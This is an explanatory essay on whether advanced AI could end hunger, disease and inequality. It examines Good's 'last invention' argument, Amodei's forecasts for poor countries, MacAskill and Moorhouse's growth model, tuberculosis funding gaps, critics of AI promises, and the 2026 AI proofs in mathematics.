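# Whether advanced AI could solve problems such as hunger and inequality, and whether failing to build it is itself a risk

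## The three claims and the terms they use

Artificial intelligence (AI) more capable than people might help to end hunger, disease, poverty and inequality. Some of the people building it give that hope as a reason for their work. Others doubt that these problems are waiting for cleverer ideas, or think the machines too dangerous to build for the sake of them. The dispute turns on three claims, which people often run together:

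- The discovery claim: AI at least as capable as skilled humans would find solutions that humans have not considered.
- The delay claim: not building such AI, or building it late, is therefore itself a risk.
- The distribution claim: who receives the gains decides how much the discovery claim and the delay claim are worth.

A person can accept one of these claims and reject another. For example, someone may expect advanced AI to find cures for most diseases and still think that waiting twenty years would do less harm than launching it in a hurry.

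### Good's last invention and DeepMind's plan

I. J. Good, a British statistician who broke German codes with Alan Turing in the Second World War, had made much of the argument by 1962. Good (1959), in *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata*, imagined a machine able to design a better machine. People would then give it all the problems of science and technology, and the result would be either utopia or extermination. Good (1962), in *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence*, expected medicine to make giant strides every month. He thought the machines could also give political and economic advice, which would be needed because ending disease would cause overpopulation and the cheap robots they designed would cause unemployment. He wanted a single machine controlled by the United Nations and guessed that it would arrive in 1978. An editor added at the end of the essay that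 some scientific problems, with psychical research as the example, might stay hard even for a very good machine, because human scientists pick up clues from experiences that nobody can translate into machine language.

The classic statement of the delay claim is the opening line of *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1965): "The survival of man depends on the early construction of an ultraintelligent machine." Good meant a machine that far surpasses any human at every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is one of those activities, it would design better ones, making it "the last invention that man need ever make". In *Why a superintelligent machine may be the last thing we ever invent*, the filmmaker James Barrat points out that people who repeat the "last invention" remark usually leave out its proviso that the machine be docile enough to tell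 people how to control it. Barrat also found that Good had changed his mind. In a 1998 biographical note, Good suspected that "survival" should read "extinction", because competition between nations would make it impossible to stop the machines from taking over.

DeepMind, the AI company that joined Google in 2014, based its business plan on the discovery claim. In a conversation at Stanford that McDowell (2026) published, its co-founder Demis Hassabis recalled telling investors in 2010 that step one was to solve intelligence and step two was to use it to solve everything else. IBTimes UK reported the same aim in the company's early years under Google. Hassabis meant "everything else" to refer to the big questions in science and medicine, and he did not mention hunger or inequality. He now uses the phrase more broadly, and Google DeepMind writes of benefiting everyone and helping with humanity's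 biggest challenges. Evidence that AI can answer scientific questions is not yet evidence that it can achieve these broader goals.

### Narrow AI, AGI and superintelligence

Narrow AI is AI built for one kind of task, such as forecasting the weather. The usual example is DeepMind's AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do nearly all intellectual work at least as well as a skilled human, though definitions vary in the level of skill they require. *A Definition of AGI* (2025) requires the range and skill of a well-educated adult, measured with the kinds of tests psychologists give to people. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind study, requires only the level of the median human on most cognitive tasks. Two people who both expect AGI within five years may therefore expect rather different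 machines, and the weaker one gives less support to the discovery claim.

Superintelligence is AI far more capable than the best humans in nearly every field. Genewein and colleagues say such a system should reliably beat tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on a single problem, and do so perhaps ten times faster. They add that it would still be neither omniscient nor omnipotent.

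As of December 2026, AI systems do a good deal of professional work, and some work that no person had managed. The results that Genewein and colleagues list include a proof that solutions to the forced Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluids pushed by an outside force, can blow up in finite time, and a computer-checked proof of the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture on quantum speed-ups. AI has also translated a 500,000-line program from one programming language to another in under two weeks, and found and drafted repairs for nearly a thousand security holes in the Linux operating system. Groups of AI agents propose new uses for existing drugs. Most of these results are in mathematics and software, where a computer can check the answer. The price of a given level of performance on reasoning, mathematics and science tests has fallen about thirteenfold a year. Genewein and colleagues judge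 current models superhuman in many respects but not yet general enough to count as AGI.

### What each claim assumes

Qureshi (2026), in *How AI could create the world's biggest problems*, written for the careers charity 80,000 Hours, explains the reasoning behind the discovery claim. Society has only ever advanced as fast as people could produce and implement new ideas. If an AI could replace a human engineer, many copies of it could run at once, somewhere between thousands and hundreds of millions. The wide range reflects how little anyone knows about the number. The copies would also work on improving AI itself, so they would become more capable as they became more numerous. Some researchers conclude that a century of progress could fit into a decade.

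The phrase "produce and implement" covers two different tasks. More researchers, human or artificial, plainly help to produce ideas, but implementing one may take a budget, a road, a trained nurse or a vote in parliament. To get from faster science to the end of hunger, the discovery claim needs the further premise that hunger persists because an idea is missing, or that new ideas can make the other obstacles small. Most of the disagreement is about this premise.

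The discovery claim also depends on machines finding things that people would miss. Hassabis's evidence comes from the board game Go. When DeepMind's AlphaGo beat the champion Lee Sedol in 2016, it used strategies that nobody had found in more than two thousand years of play. But Go has fixed rules, a clear winner and unlimited practice games, which Hassabis says is partly why DeepMind began with games. Governments can't repeat a land reform many times to find out which version works.

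The delay claim takes the discovery claim as its first premise and adds three more:

- People suffer and die in the meantime from things that AGI would have put right. This is the opportunity cost of delay.
- Nothing else would have put them right nearly as soon.
- Building AGI does less expected harm than waiting.

Hassabis holds a mild form of this view. He told his Stanford audience that he would worry much more about climate, energy and disease if he did not think something like AI was on its way. But in the same conversation he weakened the second of these added premises. He would have preferred scientists to build AGI slowly in a shared laboratory like CERN, perhaps ten years later, and to spin off specialised systems like AlphaFold to cure diseases along the way. If narrow AI can provide much of the benefit, less is lost by waiting for AGI.

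A stronger form of the delay claim, known in Silicon Valley as "effective accelerationism", holds that fast, unconstrained technological development is the way to solve global problems. In *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence*, O'Neill, Vrizzi and colleagues (2026) object mainly to the movement's faith that markets will steer the technology well. They also cite a survey relevant to the premise about harm, in which about two thirds of computer scientists thought good outcomes from advanced AI more likely than bad ones, while 38% put the chance of a catastrophe such as human extinction at 10% or more. These answers are compatible, because someone can think a good outcome more likely and still consider the risk of catastrophe too high to accept.

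The distribution claim rests on two premises. The economic premise is that, unless someone intervenes, the gains go to those who own the machines or can pay for what the machines make. The ethical premise is that the value of a gain depends on who gets it. O'Neill and colleagues defend the economic premise. They note that companies in rich countries already capture most of the value from AI while people in poorer countries do much of the precarious data work, and they expect AGI to deepen this pattern unless ownership changes. They argue from incentives and supply chains and do not measure how far AI has widened any gap.

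Hassabis accepts the distribution claim. He said it would be wrong for a few people, companies or nations to take the benefits, and admitted that the field still needs concrete answers on how to spread them. He does have a plan for medicine, in which Isomorphic Labs, a drug-discovery company that grew out of DeepMind's work, would earn money from drugs for diseases of rich countries. If AI cut the cost of finding a drug from billions of dollars to tens of millions or less, the company could then look for cures for neglected diseases without needing a return. The plan depends on costs falling that far and on the owners still choosing to be generous when they do.

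### Existential risk and whose welfare counts

An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of the permanent loss of most of humanity's potential. The definition goes back to the philosopher Nick Bostrom, and *Existential Risk* restates it in terms of "Earth-originating intelligent life" and its future development. The second half of the definition could support the delay claim, because on some views a permanent refusal to build advanced AI might leave humanity stagnant, alive but without the technology or welfare it could have had. A delay of a few decades would not meet the definition, because the lost potential would not be lost permanently.

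How bad a delay in building AGI would be depends on whose welfare counts. On the person-affecting view, a choice matters only for its effects on people who exist or will exist whatever we choose. On the impersonal view, the welfare of possible future people counts too, even if the choice decides whether they will exist. Suppose delaying AGI by thirty years lowers the chance of extinction by one percentage point. On the person-affecting view, that reduction justifies the delay only if it outweighs the lives AGI would have saved in those thirty years. On the impersonal view, the reduction also protects all the generations that extinction would prevent, so it is very hard to outweigh.

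A separate question is how to compare benefits to the rich with benefits to the poor. Derek Parfit describes utilitarians as wanting the greatest sum of benefits. Prioritarianism is the view that a benefit matters more the worse off its recipient is. Parfit's *Equality and Priority* (1997) uses a scale on which the step from 99 to 100 benefits a person exactly as much as the step from 9 to 10. A utilitarian is indifferent between the two steps, while a prioritarian prefers the step from 9 to 10, and does so more strongly the faster moral weight falls as well-being rises. If moral value grows with the square root of well-being, for example, the poorer person's step counts for about three times as much (0.162 against 0.050). On this view, a smaller benefit to someone badly off can outweigh a larger one to someone better off, as Otsuka notes in *Prioritarianism and the Measure of Utility*.

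Prioritarians and egalitarians often support the same policies, but they can judge the same outcome differently. If AI doubled the incomes of the rich and raised those of the poor by a tenth, a prioritarian would count both changes as gains and give more weight to the gain to the poor. An egalitarian would also count the wider gap as a loss.

### Which inequality

"Inequality" covers several gaps, including the gap between rich and poor within a country and the gap between countries, such as between the average Kenyan and the average American. These two can move in opposite directions. If AI made a poor country grow quickly and all the new income went to its richest tenth, the gap between countries would narrow while the gap inside that country widened.

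Wealth also differs from access to what people need. A free malaria vaccine would bring poor children's health closer to that of rich children without changing who owns land and shares. So forecasts that AI will spread medicine widely and that it will concentrate wealth could both come true in the same decade.

### Four steps in solving a problem

To solve a problem such as a disease, people have to discover a remedy, pay for it, deliver it, and keep it in place despite opposition from those who lose by it. The discovery claim applies most directly to the first step. Much of the work can remain after a remedy is discovered, as it has with tuberculosis, a bacterial infection that mostly attacks the lungs.

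Doctors have had drugs that cure tuberculosis for decades. *WHO report* (Smith, 2026), a summary of the World Health Organization's figures, reports that treatment succeeds in about 90% of ordinary cases. *世卫：2025年全球结核病发病和死亡人数继续下降* (Wang, 2026), an article for the Chinese news agency Xinhua, reports that timely treatment has saved about 86 million lives since 2000. Even so, 10.6 million people fell ill in 2025 and 1.13 million died, more than from any other single infectious agent. Some discovery is still needed, since treatment succeeds in only about 70% of cases that resist rifampicin, the main drug. The head of the WHO has asked for faster work on new tools.

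Low- and middle-income countries and their donors spent $6.6 billion on tuberculosis in 2025, well short of the target of $22 billion a year by 2027 (Shetty, 2026, *Global Tuberculosis Burden Declining, But Five Years Behind Schedule*). That spending comes to less than $800 for each of the 8.4 million people newly diagnosed, including testing and prevention. This is cheap by the standards of modern medicine, but the disease is still expensive for patients. In surveys from 41 countries, 47% of affected households lost more than a fifth of a year's income to it, counting travel and missed wages.

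Then the remedy has to reach people. Some 2.2 million of those who fell ill with tuberculosis in 2025 are missing from official counts because no one diagnosed them or reported the diagnosis. Of an estimated 370,000 people with rifampicin-resistant tuberculosis, 42% started treatment. A new test cheap and simple enough for a village clinic would find more of the missing patients and lower costs, so a defender of the discovery claim can still argue that intelligence could help with payment and delivery.

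Keeping the remedy in place is the step that tuberculosis illustrates least well, because hardly anyone profits from the disease. The nearest thing to opposition is competition for money. International donors cut their contribution by 14% in 2025, to $940 million. Governments' own spending more than covered the loss that year, but the WHO fears that further cuts could undo some of the progress. Measures against wealth inequality inherently face opposition. O'Neill and colleagues propose a wealth tax and a universal basic income in case AI replaces most human labour. Neither idea is new, and the people who would pay the tax are the ones best able to fight it or have it repealed.

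## Amodei's forecast of what powerful AI would do for poor countries

In October 2024, Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, published *Machines of Loving Grace*, the most detailed hopeful forecast by the head of any AI company. It describes the 5 to 10 years after "powerful AI" arrives, assuming everything goes right. Amodei has worked in biology and neuroscience but calls himself an informed amateur in economic development. He presents his figures as educated guesses and expects many of the details to be wrong.

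Amodei defines powerful AI as a system smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields, able to work alone for days or weeks and to direct laboratory equipment through a computer. Its owner could run millions of copies, each working 10 to 100 times as fast as a person. He calls this a "country of geniuses in a datacenter". This standard is far higher than the usual ones for AGI, so someone could expect AGI soon and still doubt his forecast. Amodei thought powerful AI might come as early as 2026.

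### Five limits on intelligence

An air force that has run out of planes gains little by hiring more pilots. Economists would say that the marginal return to pilots is low, and Amodei wants people to ask the same thing about intelligence: how much does being smarter help with a given task, and how soon? He thinks these returns to intelligence vary a great deal between fields. He rejects the idea that superior AI would transform the world within days, and also the idea that missing data and social obstacles would leave it with little to add. In his account five things hold intelligence back:

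- Speed of the outside world. Cells and animals grow at their own pace, and many experiments have to wait for the results of earlier ones. A cure for cancer may therefore take some minimum time, however clever the researchers are.
- Need for data. Particle physicists have plenty of theories but too few measurements from accelerators to choose between them.
- Intrinsic complexity. When three stars or planets pull on one another, tiny errors in measuring them grow exponentially, so even a vastly better computer could predict their paths only slightly further ahead.
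- Constraints from humans. Clinical trials have legal requirements, people are slow to change their habits, and governments behave as they do. Nuclear power and supersonic flight both worked, but in Amodei's view regulation or misplaced fear kept them from mattering much.
- Physical laws. Nothing travels faster than light, and a chip can hold only so many transistors before it becomes unreliable.

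Amodei expects AI to get around most of these limits over time, and he treats only the laws of physics as absolute. For example, AI might develop cell cultures that replace animal experiments, or help create jurisdictions where clinical trials involve less bureaucracy.

Most of the limits on the list concern discovery. Paying for a remedy, delivering it and defending it against opponents all fall under the fourth limit, so lack of money is not listed separately, and a slow drug regulator belongs to the same category as a minister who steals the health budget. The framework is therefore more useful for judging what AI could do in laboratories than what it could do about poverty.

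### A century of medicine in a decade

Amodei's strongest case is biology. He estimates that more than half of the field's progress comes from about one major discovery a year, usually a new way of measuring or altering living things. His favourite example is gene editing with CRISPR, a part of the immune system of bacteria. Biologists had known about CRISPR since the 1980s but took another 25 years to see that it could edit almost any gene. The same few researchers tend to make several such discoveries, which suggests that the discoveries depend more on skill than on luck. So he guesses that powerful AI could make them at least ten times as fast and fit 50 to 100 years of progress into 5 to 10. He doubts that anyone could fit 100 years of progress into one year, because experiments take time and some have to follow others.

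Amodei's argument relies on a handful of successes picked in hindsight, and other discoveries may have come as soon as the instruments allowed. But he has a good answer to the usual worry about clinical trials. Trials are slow largely because most new drugs barely work, and researchers need huge studies to detect a small effect. The mRNA vaccines for COVID-19 worked very well, and regulators approved them in nine months.

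Amodei also says that new medicines generally get used once they are developed. Tuberculosis is a counterexample, since many patients go untreated. The statement fits rich countries better, and he treats access in poor countries as a separate problem.

### Half the health benefits and 20% growth

Income per head is about $2,000 a year in sub-Saharan Africa and about $75,000 in the United States. Amodei writes that it would be "a terrible moral failure" if AI made rich countries richer and did little for poor ones. He is most hopeful about health, and thinks perhaps 50% of AI's health benefits could reach even the poorest countries within 5 to 10 years. He cites the eradication of smallpox, a top-down campaign, as a precedent. AI could plan such campaigns better, and some inventions would make them easier. A malaria vaccine that works after one dose needs far less organisation than treating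 every new infection, and releasing mosquitoes that cannot carry the parasite needs even less. He gives no calculation for the 50%, and says even that would take a huge effort by charities, governments and AI companies.

For the economy he describes a "dream scenario" in which poor countries grow by 20% a year. Ten points would come from better economic decisions made with AI, and ten from the spread of new technology, including medicine. He says this would bring sub-Saharan Africa to China's current income per head in 5 to 10 years. He gives no figure for China, but it was roughly $13,000 in 2024 at market exchange rates. Starting from $2,000, compound growth gives the following results:

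| Growth assumed | Income per head after 5 years | After 10 years |
|---|---|---|
| 20% a year per head | $5,000 | $12,400 |
| 20% a year in total, with population growing 2.5% a year | $4,400 | $9,700 |
| 10% a year per head | $3,200 | $5,200 |

The claim about China is therefore barely true after ten years and far from true after five. The calculation also treats his 20% as growth in GDP per head. He writes of growth in GDP, and Africa's population is growing by about 2.5% a year, so growth per head would be lower. He makes a bolder claim that much of the rest of the developing world would pass the current income of the United States. To do that in ten years, a country would have to start at about $12,100 a head. India, which starts at under $3,000, would reach less than a quarter of the US level.

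In Amodei's dream scenario, poor countries grow by 20% a year, half of it from better economic policy and half from the spread of new technology. His best precedent reaches only half that target. Several East Asian economies grew by about 10% a year late in the twentieth century, and he credits a few good decisions by their planners, such as building export industries. He suggests that "AI finance ministers and central bankers" might match or beat that record. But automation could close the route of exporting factory goods made by cheap labour, and he admits that countries which have not yet industrialised may find it harder to develop. The growth from better policy is therefore less certain than the growth from technology, which can spread without a plan, as mobile phones did in Africa through ordinary markets.

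Economic modelling gives lower numbers. RAND, an American research organisation, compared an economy in which AI only assists workers with one in which autonomous AI can replace them completely. Autonomous AI added an average of 3.8 percentage points to yearly growth across many simulated runs, with a median of 2.6. RAND calls this an upper bound because it assumes that the AI is safe and that people deploy it successfully. Much of Amodei's 20% would therefore have to come from something other than AI's autonomy, though the comparison is loose because RAND measured the difference between two kinds of AI, while he was imagining a best case for poor countries.

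### Why he is less sure about poverty

Amodei says he is less confident that AI can reduce inequality and raise growth than that it can invent technology, because economies involve many constraints from humans and much intrinsic complexity, two of his five limits. He doubts that an AI could plan a whole economy, and thinks governments shouldn't hand over their economic policy even if it could. The remaining problem is how to persuade governments to take an AI's advice while respecting their right to decide for themselves.

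Corruption makes all of this harder. It deepens poverty, which breeds more corruption, and the weak institutions that an AI's plan is meant to improve would also have to carry it out. Amodei replies that many countries have gone from poor to rich, and that the decisions behind their success look like ones that cleverer advisers would make better. This is reasonable, but it assumes that bad decisions are mostly mistakes. Better advice changes little when bad decisions benefit the people who make them, as when a finance minister profits from a bad import licence.

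Amodei also worries that some people will opt out of new technologies, as some parents refuse vaccines. Those least able to make good decisions might refuse the technologies that would help them decide better, and so fall further and further behind. He thinks coercion would be wrong, but is reassured that most people who complain about a new technology end up using it. He is more optimistic about access within rich countries, because markets there tend to lower prices and voters can demand treatment for everyone. He treats inequality of wealth as a separate, harder problem and offers little detail on how to solve it, suggesting only that the answer might be a large universal basic income or a kind of economy that nobody has yet imagined.

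### What changed by January 2026

The sequel, *The Adolescence of Technology*, published in January 2026, gives wealth a more central place. Amodei keeps the country of geniuses and most of the optimism about science but concentrates on what could go wrong. He repeats a warning that AI could displace half of all entry-level office jobs within one to five years. Workers moved to other tasks when earlier machines took over particular ones, but he argues that AI is a substitute for human labour in general and would also be good at the jobs that displaced workers might move to.

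Amodei compares today's concentration of wealth with the Gilded Age of the late nineteenth century, when John D. Rockefeller's fortune came to about 2% of American GDP. The same share today would be $600 billion, and Elon Musk already had about $700 billion when Amodei wrote. If AI companies came to earn $3 trillion a year and investors valued them at $30 trillion, some people would own trillions. Amodei fears "a level of wealth concentration that will break society". Part of his reason is that ordinary people have influence in democracies partly because the economy needs their work, and they may lose that influence if their work is no longer needed.

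He proposes progressive taxation, possibly aimed at AI companies, and warns other billionaires that if they oppose a well-designed tax, they will get a bad one "designed by a mob". He also wants a revival of philanthropy, and reports that Anthropic's co-founders have pledged to give away 80% of their wealth. These remedies mainly suit people in rich countries. A tax on American AI companies would pay for schools or clinics in Malawi only if Congress chose to send the money there. He mentions the developing world only once in this part of the essay, when he says that charity and American aid have saved tens of millions of lives there.

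The sequel also weakens the dream scenario, because catch-up growth requires poor countries to grow faster than rich ones, and Amodei now suggests that growth of 10–20% a year may be possible for the economy in general, not just for poor countries. The average American has about 37 times the income of the average person in sub-Saharan Africa. If income per person grew by 20% a year in Africa and 10% in the United States, that ratio would fall to about 16 in ten years, although the gap in dollars would grow from $73,000 to about $182,000. If both grew by 20%, the ratio would not change. In either case Africans would have about six times their current income, which a prioritarian would welcome.

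### How much progress a century contains

The philosopher William MacAskill and his colleague Fin Moorhouse reach a similar headline by a more explicit route. In March 2025 MacAskill and Moorhouse, in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, argued that AI could drive a century of technological progress in a decade. In their model the growth rate of technology depends on the number of researchers S and the level of technology already reached, A:

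growth rate of A = α × S^λ × A^(−β)

Here α is a constant. The exponent λ, set at 0.75, accounts for researchers duplicating one another's work, so that doubling their number less than doubles their output. The exponent β, set at 2.4, accounts for ideas getting harder to find. If the number of researchers grows by roughly 4% a year, as it has, technology improves by 0.75 × 4% ÷ 2.4, or 1.25% a year. For technology to improve ten times as fast for ten years, research effort would have to grow about 600-fold. In the paper's conservative scenario, AI research effort grows fivefold a year after it matches that of humans. That is about ten-million-fold growth in a decade, which would yield more than 300 years of progress.

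MacAskill and Moorhouse consider the objection that thinking is only part of research. Following a suggestion by the economist Phil Trammell, they try a version of the model in which each extra researcher helps less because progress has to wait for experiments. The same ten-million-fold increase then speeds up progress only about thirteenfold, and they concede that the case is no longer clear once ideas also get harder to find. Their main defence is that a century of progress is an average across fields, so rapid progress in mathematics, computer science and simulation could make up for slower fields, even if medicine made no progress.

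That defence may uphold the headline claim, but a century of progress that left out medicine would do little for people with tuberculosis and would be very different from the one Amodei describes.

MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate that technology has raised average incomes by about 1% a year, which multiplies them by 2.7 over a century. The same gain in ten years would require growth of 10.5% a year, close to the ten points that Amodei attributes to spreading technology in his dream scenario. That scenario therefore needs roughly the whole century of progress to reach African farms and workshops within the decade, although he expects only half of the health benefits to get there. Poor countries could make up some of the shortfall by adopting older technology they don't yet use. MacAskill and Moorhouse also warn that the gains would take time to spread and might go to only a few people.

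### Which problems can wait

MacAskill and Moorhouse accept that people should perhaps leave some problems to AI if it will soon be much better at solving them. If AI is about to speed up drug discovery dramatically, for example, searching for new drugs without it today will matter only until the AI arrives, because its results will then far exceed the earlier ones.

They think people need to settle how to share AI's benefits before those benefits exist. Before anyone has superintelligence, the United States and China might each agree that the winner will share power and resources, because a guaranteed 20% is worth more to each than a 20% chance of everything. Once one of them has won, it has no reason to agree. Deals within a country also get harder to make as people learn who stands to gain. People can't count on a later, wiser AI to undo a seizure of power, because those who seized it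 would control the AI.

*AI can solve all EA problems, so why keep focusing on them?* (Albert, 2025) asks why people who expect superintelligence still spend money on global health. Albert wanted more of that money to go to making AI safe. He posted the question on a forum for effective altruism, a movement that tries to find where money and effort do the most good. One reader replied that even if AGI were certain to arrive in five years and eradicate every disease, many children would die of malaria before then, and donations could save some of them. Tuberculosis alone would kill more than five million people in those five years at the 2025 rate.

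The reply is sound, and it shows where the drug-discovery example stops applying. AI would later find the drug candidate that a researcher finds today, but no later invention could bring back a child who died for lack of a mosquito net. Optimism about AI strengthens the case for the net, since a child who survives until powerful AI arrives might share in the 150-year lifespan that Amodei thinks possible. The same reasoning applies to feeding people in a famine. Expecting AI soon is a better reason to cut back on slow projects, such as a twenty-year crop-breeding programme, though a donor who stops funding one is still betting that AI will arrive soon enough and that its benefits will reach the people the project would have helped.

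Albert's argument for AI safety is harder to dismiss, because a catastrophe would kill the children too. The case for donating then depends on whether an extra donation makes any difference. Another reader doubted that his money or time could affect AGI, but he could see how to use them well in global health. Many small donors will be in the same position, though some large donors could affect AGI.

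### Who gains from the promises

Amodei has an obvious interest in people believing that AI will do great things. He writes that AI companies that talk about the benefits "can come off like propagandists", and that spending too much time "talking your book" (traders' slang for praising what one owns) is bad for the soul. He gives this as one reason why Anthropic had talked mostly about risks.

James O'Sullivan, a lecturer at University College Cork, treats the warnings and the promises about AI as parts of one sales pitch in *The Politics Of Superintelligence*, an essay for the magazine Noema in December 2025. He argues that people who say they are building humanity's last invention can ask for vast investment and light regulation, and can present themselves as the only responsible people for the job. He calls Anthropic's emphasis on safety "theatre". He also argues that the promised benefits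 are used to excuse present harms. Companies answer complaints about energy use by saying that AGI may solve climate change, and badly paid workers in poor countries suffer trauma from sorting violent images to train AI filters.

He also objects to talk of inevitability, which he thinks presents a choice as a fact of nature. Amodei calls the idea of stopping or even substantially slowing AI "fundamentally untenable", because other companies or authoritarian governments would carry on. That may well be true, but it is a convenient view for someone who runs an AI company.

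O'Sullivan's argument is stronger on who decides than on what AI can do. A forecast can be both self-serving and correct, and he doesn't estimate how many lives better medicine might save. He calls AGI speculative fiction, a claim that has been harder to defend since the mathematical results of 2026. Similarly, Donovan (2025), in *What Happens When 'Superintelligence' Doesn't Appear in a Few Months?*, compares AI enthusiasts to promoters of fusion energy, who always say utopia is one more round of investment away. AI has since delivered much of what its promoters promised in mathematics and software, though not on poverty.

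Oxford professors Mittelstadt and Wachter (2026) argue in *Expert Comment* that the public, which funds and fuels AI, should ask for more than promises of economic growth. Even growth at Amodei's 20% rate would leave open who gets the new income.

Stephen Cave, a Cambridge academic who directs a centre on the future of intelligence, thinks the answer is better utopias. In *Principles for a New Utopianism* (Cave, 2026), he argues that averting apocalypse is not enough, and that if AGI is to transform society, people must first decide which transformations they want. Given the turmoil of the twentieth century, he recommends a pragmatic utopianism of "humility and hope". Amodei likewise calls his own essay a starting point for experts who could write a better one. But Cave's essay appeared on the website of the DeepMind Institute, which belongs to Google DeepMind, and O'Sullivan had already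 complained that universities were lending their authority to the industry's account of AI.

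## AI proofs of 2026 as a test of whether machines find what people miss

Amodei's and MacAskill's forecasts both assume that AI will make discoveries that people would have missed or made much later. Mathematics offers the best test of this, because experts had tried and failed for decades to solve its famous open problems, and a proof is either right or wrong. In 2026, AI systems, or people working closely with them, solved dozens of these problems.

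### From eight multiplications to seven

A matrix is a grid of numbers. Computers multiply matrices all the time for graphics, weather forecasts and AI. In the schoolbook method, a computer finds each number in the product of two n-by-n matrices by taking a row of the first and a column of the second, multiplying them pair by pair and adding up the results. That takes n multiplications for each of the product's n² numbers, or n³ in total.

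For two-by-two grids that means eight multiplications, which Pietraho (2022), in *Fast matrix multiplication*, writes out in full. The top right number, for example, is a₁₁b₁₂ + a₁₂b₂₂, where a₁₂ stands for the number in row 1 and column 2 of the first grid. In 1969 the German mathematician Volker Strassen showed that seven multiplications are enough. Two of his seven products are:

- a₁₁ × (b₁₂ − b₂₂)
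- (a₁₁ + a₁₂) × b₂₂

Adding the two products cancels the term a₁₁b₂₂ and leaves the top right number. This alone saves no multiplications, but Strassen uses the first product again for the bottom right number and the second again for the top left. By sharing products this way, he gets all four numbers from seven multiplications but needs some extra additions.

Strassen's method avoids more multiplications on larger grids because it can be applied repeatedly. A grid of 1,024 by 1,024 can be cut into quarters, with each quarter treated as a single entry, and the quarters can be cut the same way, ten times in all. This takes 7¹⁰ multiplications, or about 282 million, compared with 8¹⁰, or about 1.07 billion, for the schoolbook method. *Notes on Fast Matrix Multiplication* (Chan, 2020) explains that the work for a large n by n grid grows roughly as n to the power 2.81.

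The exponent of matrix multiplication is the lowest power of n that any method can approach. It can't be below 2, because every method must produce n² numbers. Many researchers expected it to be exactly 2, and Quanta Magazine's *Matrix Multiplication Inches Closer to Mythic Goal* (2021) called "exponent two" the field's target. But decades of work had lowered the best known exponent only to about 2.37, and the article reported that the method behind the latest record had reached its limit.

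In October 2026 OpenAI released an AI-written proof that an exponent of 9/4, or 2.25, is possible for matrix multiplication. *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2* (Maier, 2026) reports that on 24 November the company released a second proof that no lower exponent is possible. The table shows what each exponent means for very large matrices.

| Method or result | Exponent | Growth in work when n doubles |
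|---|---|---|
| Schoolbook | 3 | 8 times |
| Strassen, 1969 | 2.81 | 7 times |
| Best bound before OpenAI's | 2.37 | 5.2 times |
| OpenAI, 2026 (the true value) | 2.25 | 4.8 times |
| What many researchers expected | 2 | 4 times |

### How the faster method works

The key step concerns polynomials, expressions such as 3 + 2z + 5z². Pass (2026), in *Matrix Multiplication from Polynomial Packings*, gives a version that needs little advanced mathematics. Suppose the task is to multiply one polynomial A by each of c + 1 others, P₁, P₂ and so on. Doing it directly takes c + 1 multiplications, but c will do:

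1. Multiply A by the differences P₁ − zP₂, P₂ − zP₃ and so on. There are only c of these.
2. Multiply the second result by z, the third by z² and so on, then add everything up. The terms in the middle cancel and leave AP₁ − zᶜAPc₊₁.
3. If c is large enough, the two surviving products have no power of z in common, so AP₁ can be read straight off. The other products follow one at a time from the differences.

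Each difference is slightly longer than the original polynomials, however, and this extra length uses up the saving. The real gain comes from the gap between the two surviving products, where every coefficient is zero. Generalising a step in OpenAI's proof, Pass puts part of yet another product into the gap, multiplied by a symbol ε that drops out at the end. Now c multiplications give c + 2 useful results. Pass repeats the trick in many variables to multiply the gain, and can then reach any exponent above

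(3/2) × log(1 + 3/(c − 1)) ÷ log(1 + 2/c)

With c = 100 this is about 2.26. As c grows, the ratio of the logarithms approaches 3/2 and the whole expression approaches 9/4.

Polynomials and cancelling sums are old tools, so mathematicians could have found this method decades ago. But they had been refining another method, which Aaronson (2026), in *The Mathocalypse*, calls completely different from OpenAI's. OpenAI's own proof was harder to follow, because it used an abstract theory of Strassen's and did not give the algorithm explicitly. Still, people could understand the idea quickly once they had it. Within a month Pass had written the algorithm out, and so had Shpilka (2026), in *Exposition of OpenAI's Matrix Multiplication in Exponent 9/4 (and an explicit algorithm)*.

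The November proof that no algorithm can beat 9/4 runs to 111 pages. Maier outlines it as a proof by contradiction. If a faster algorithm existed, someone could use it to repeatedly shrink a network that tests whether all the words in a list are different, until it was smaller than any such network can be. The machine therefore proved that the faster algorithm researchers were looking for doesn't exist.

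The algorithm will not make anyone's computer run faster. Pass calls it "galactic", meaning that its fixed overhead is so large that it would help only on impractically large grids. Aaronson, a computer scientist at the University of Texas, knew of no direct practical use for any of the results that OpenAI released that week, but he expected some of the ideas to become useful once people understood them.

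### New constructions and old tricks

The Unique Games Conjecture, which Subhash Khot proposed in 2002, concerns puzzles with many variables and many rules. Each rule links two variables, so that the value of one determines the value of the other. If all the rules can hold at once, it is easy to find a solution by guessing one value and following the rules. Khot conjectured that when almost all of the rules, but not all of them, can hold together, it is NP-hard even to tell the puzzle from one in which hardly any can. NP-hard means at least as hard as a huge family of problems for which nobody knows a fast method.

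The conjecture matters because it implies limits on approximation. Suppose an organiser wants to split a crowd between two rooms so as to separate as many quarrelling pairs as possible. A method from the 1990s always separates at least 87.8% as many pairs as the best possible split. If the conjecture holds, guaranteeing a higher percentage is NP-hard.

OpenAI released an AI proof on 6 October, along with a version for Lean, a program that checks every step of a proof. Dana Moshkovitz, a complexity theorist who had worked towards a proof for many years, told her husband, Aaronson, that it "invents a completely new bizarre code with a noise test". She also found the paper horribly written and impossible to read without AI help, and suspected that a more natural proof might exist. Her reaction is good evidence that the AI found an idea people had missed, since few people were better placed to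 recognise a familiar one.

But human experts were also making progress. Quanta Magazine's *As AI Closed In on 'Unique Games' Proof* (2026) describes how three computer scientists, hearing rumours of the AI proof, rushed to publish their own milestone result. People might have proved the conjecture in ten years, or in fifty. Finding something like a cure that much sooner could save millions of lives, but it is different from finding what people would never have found.

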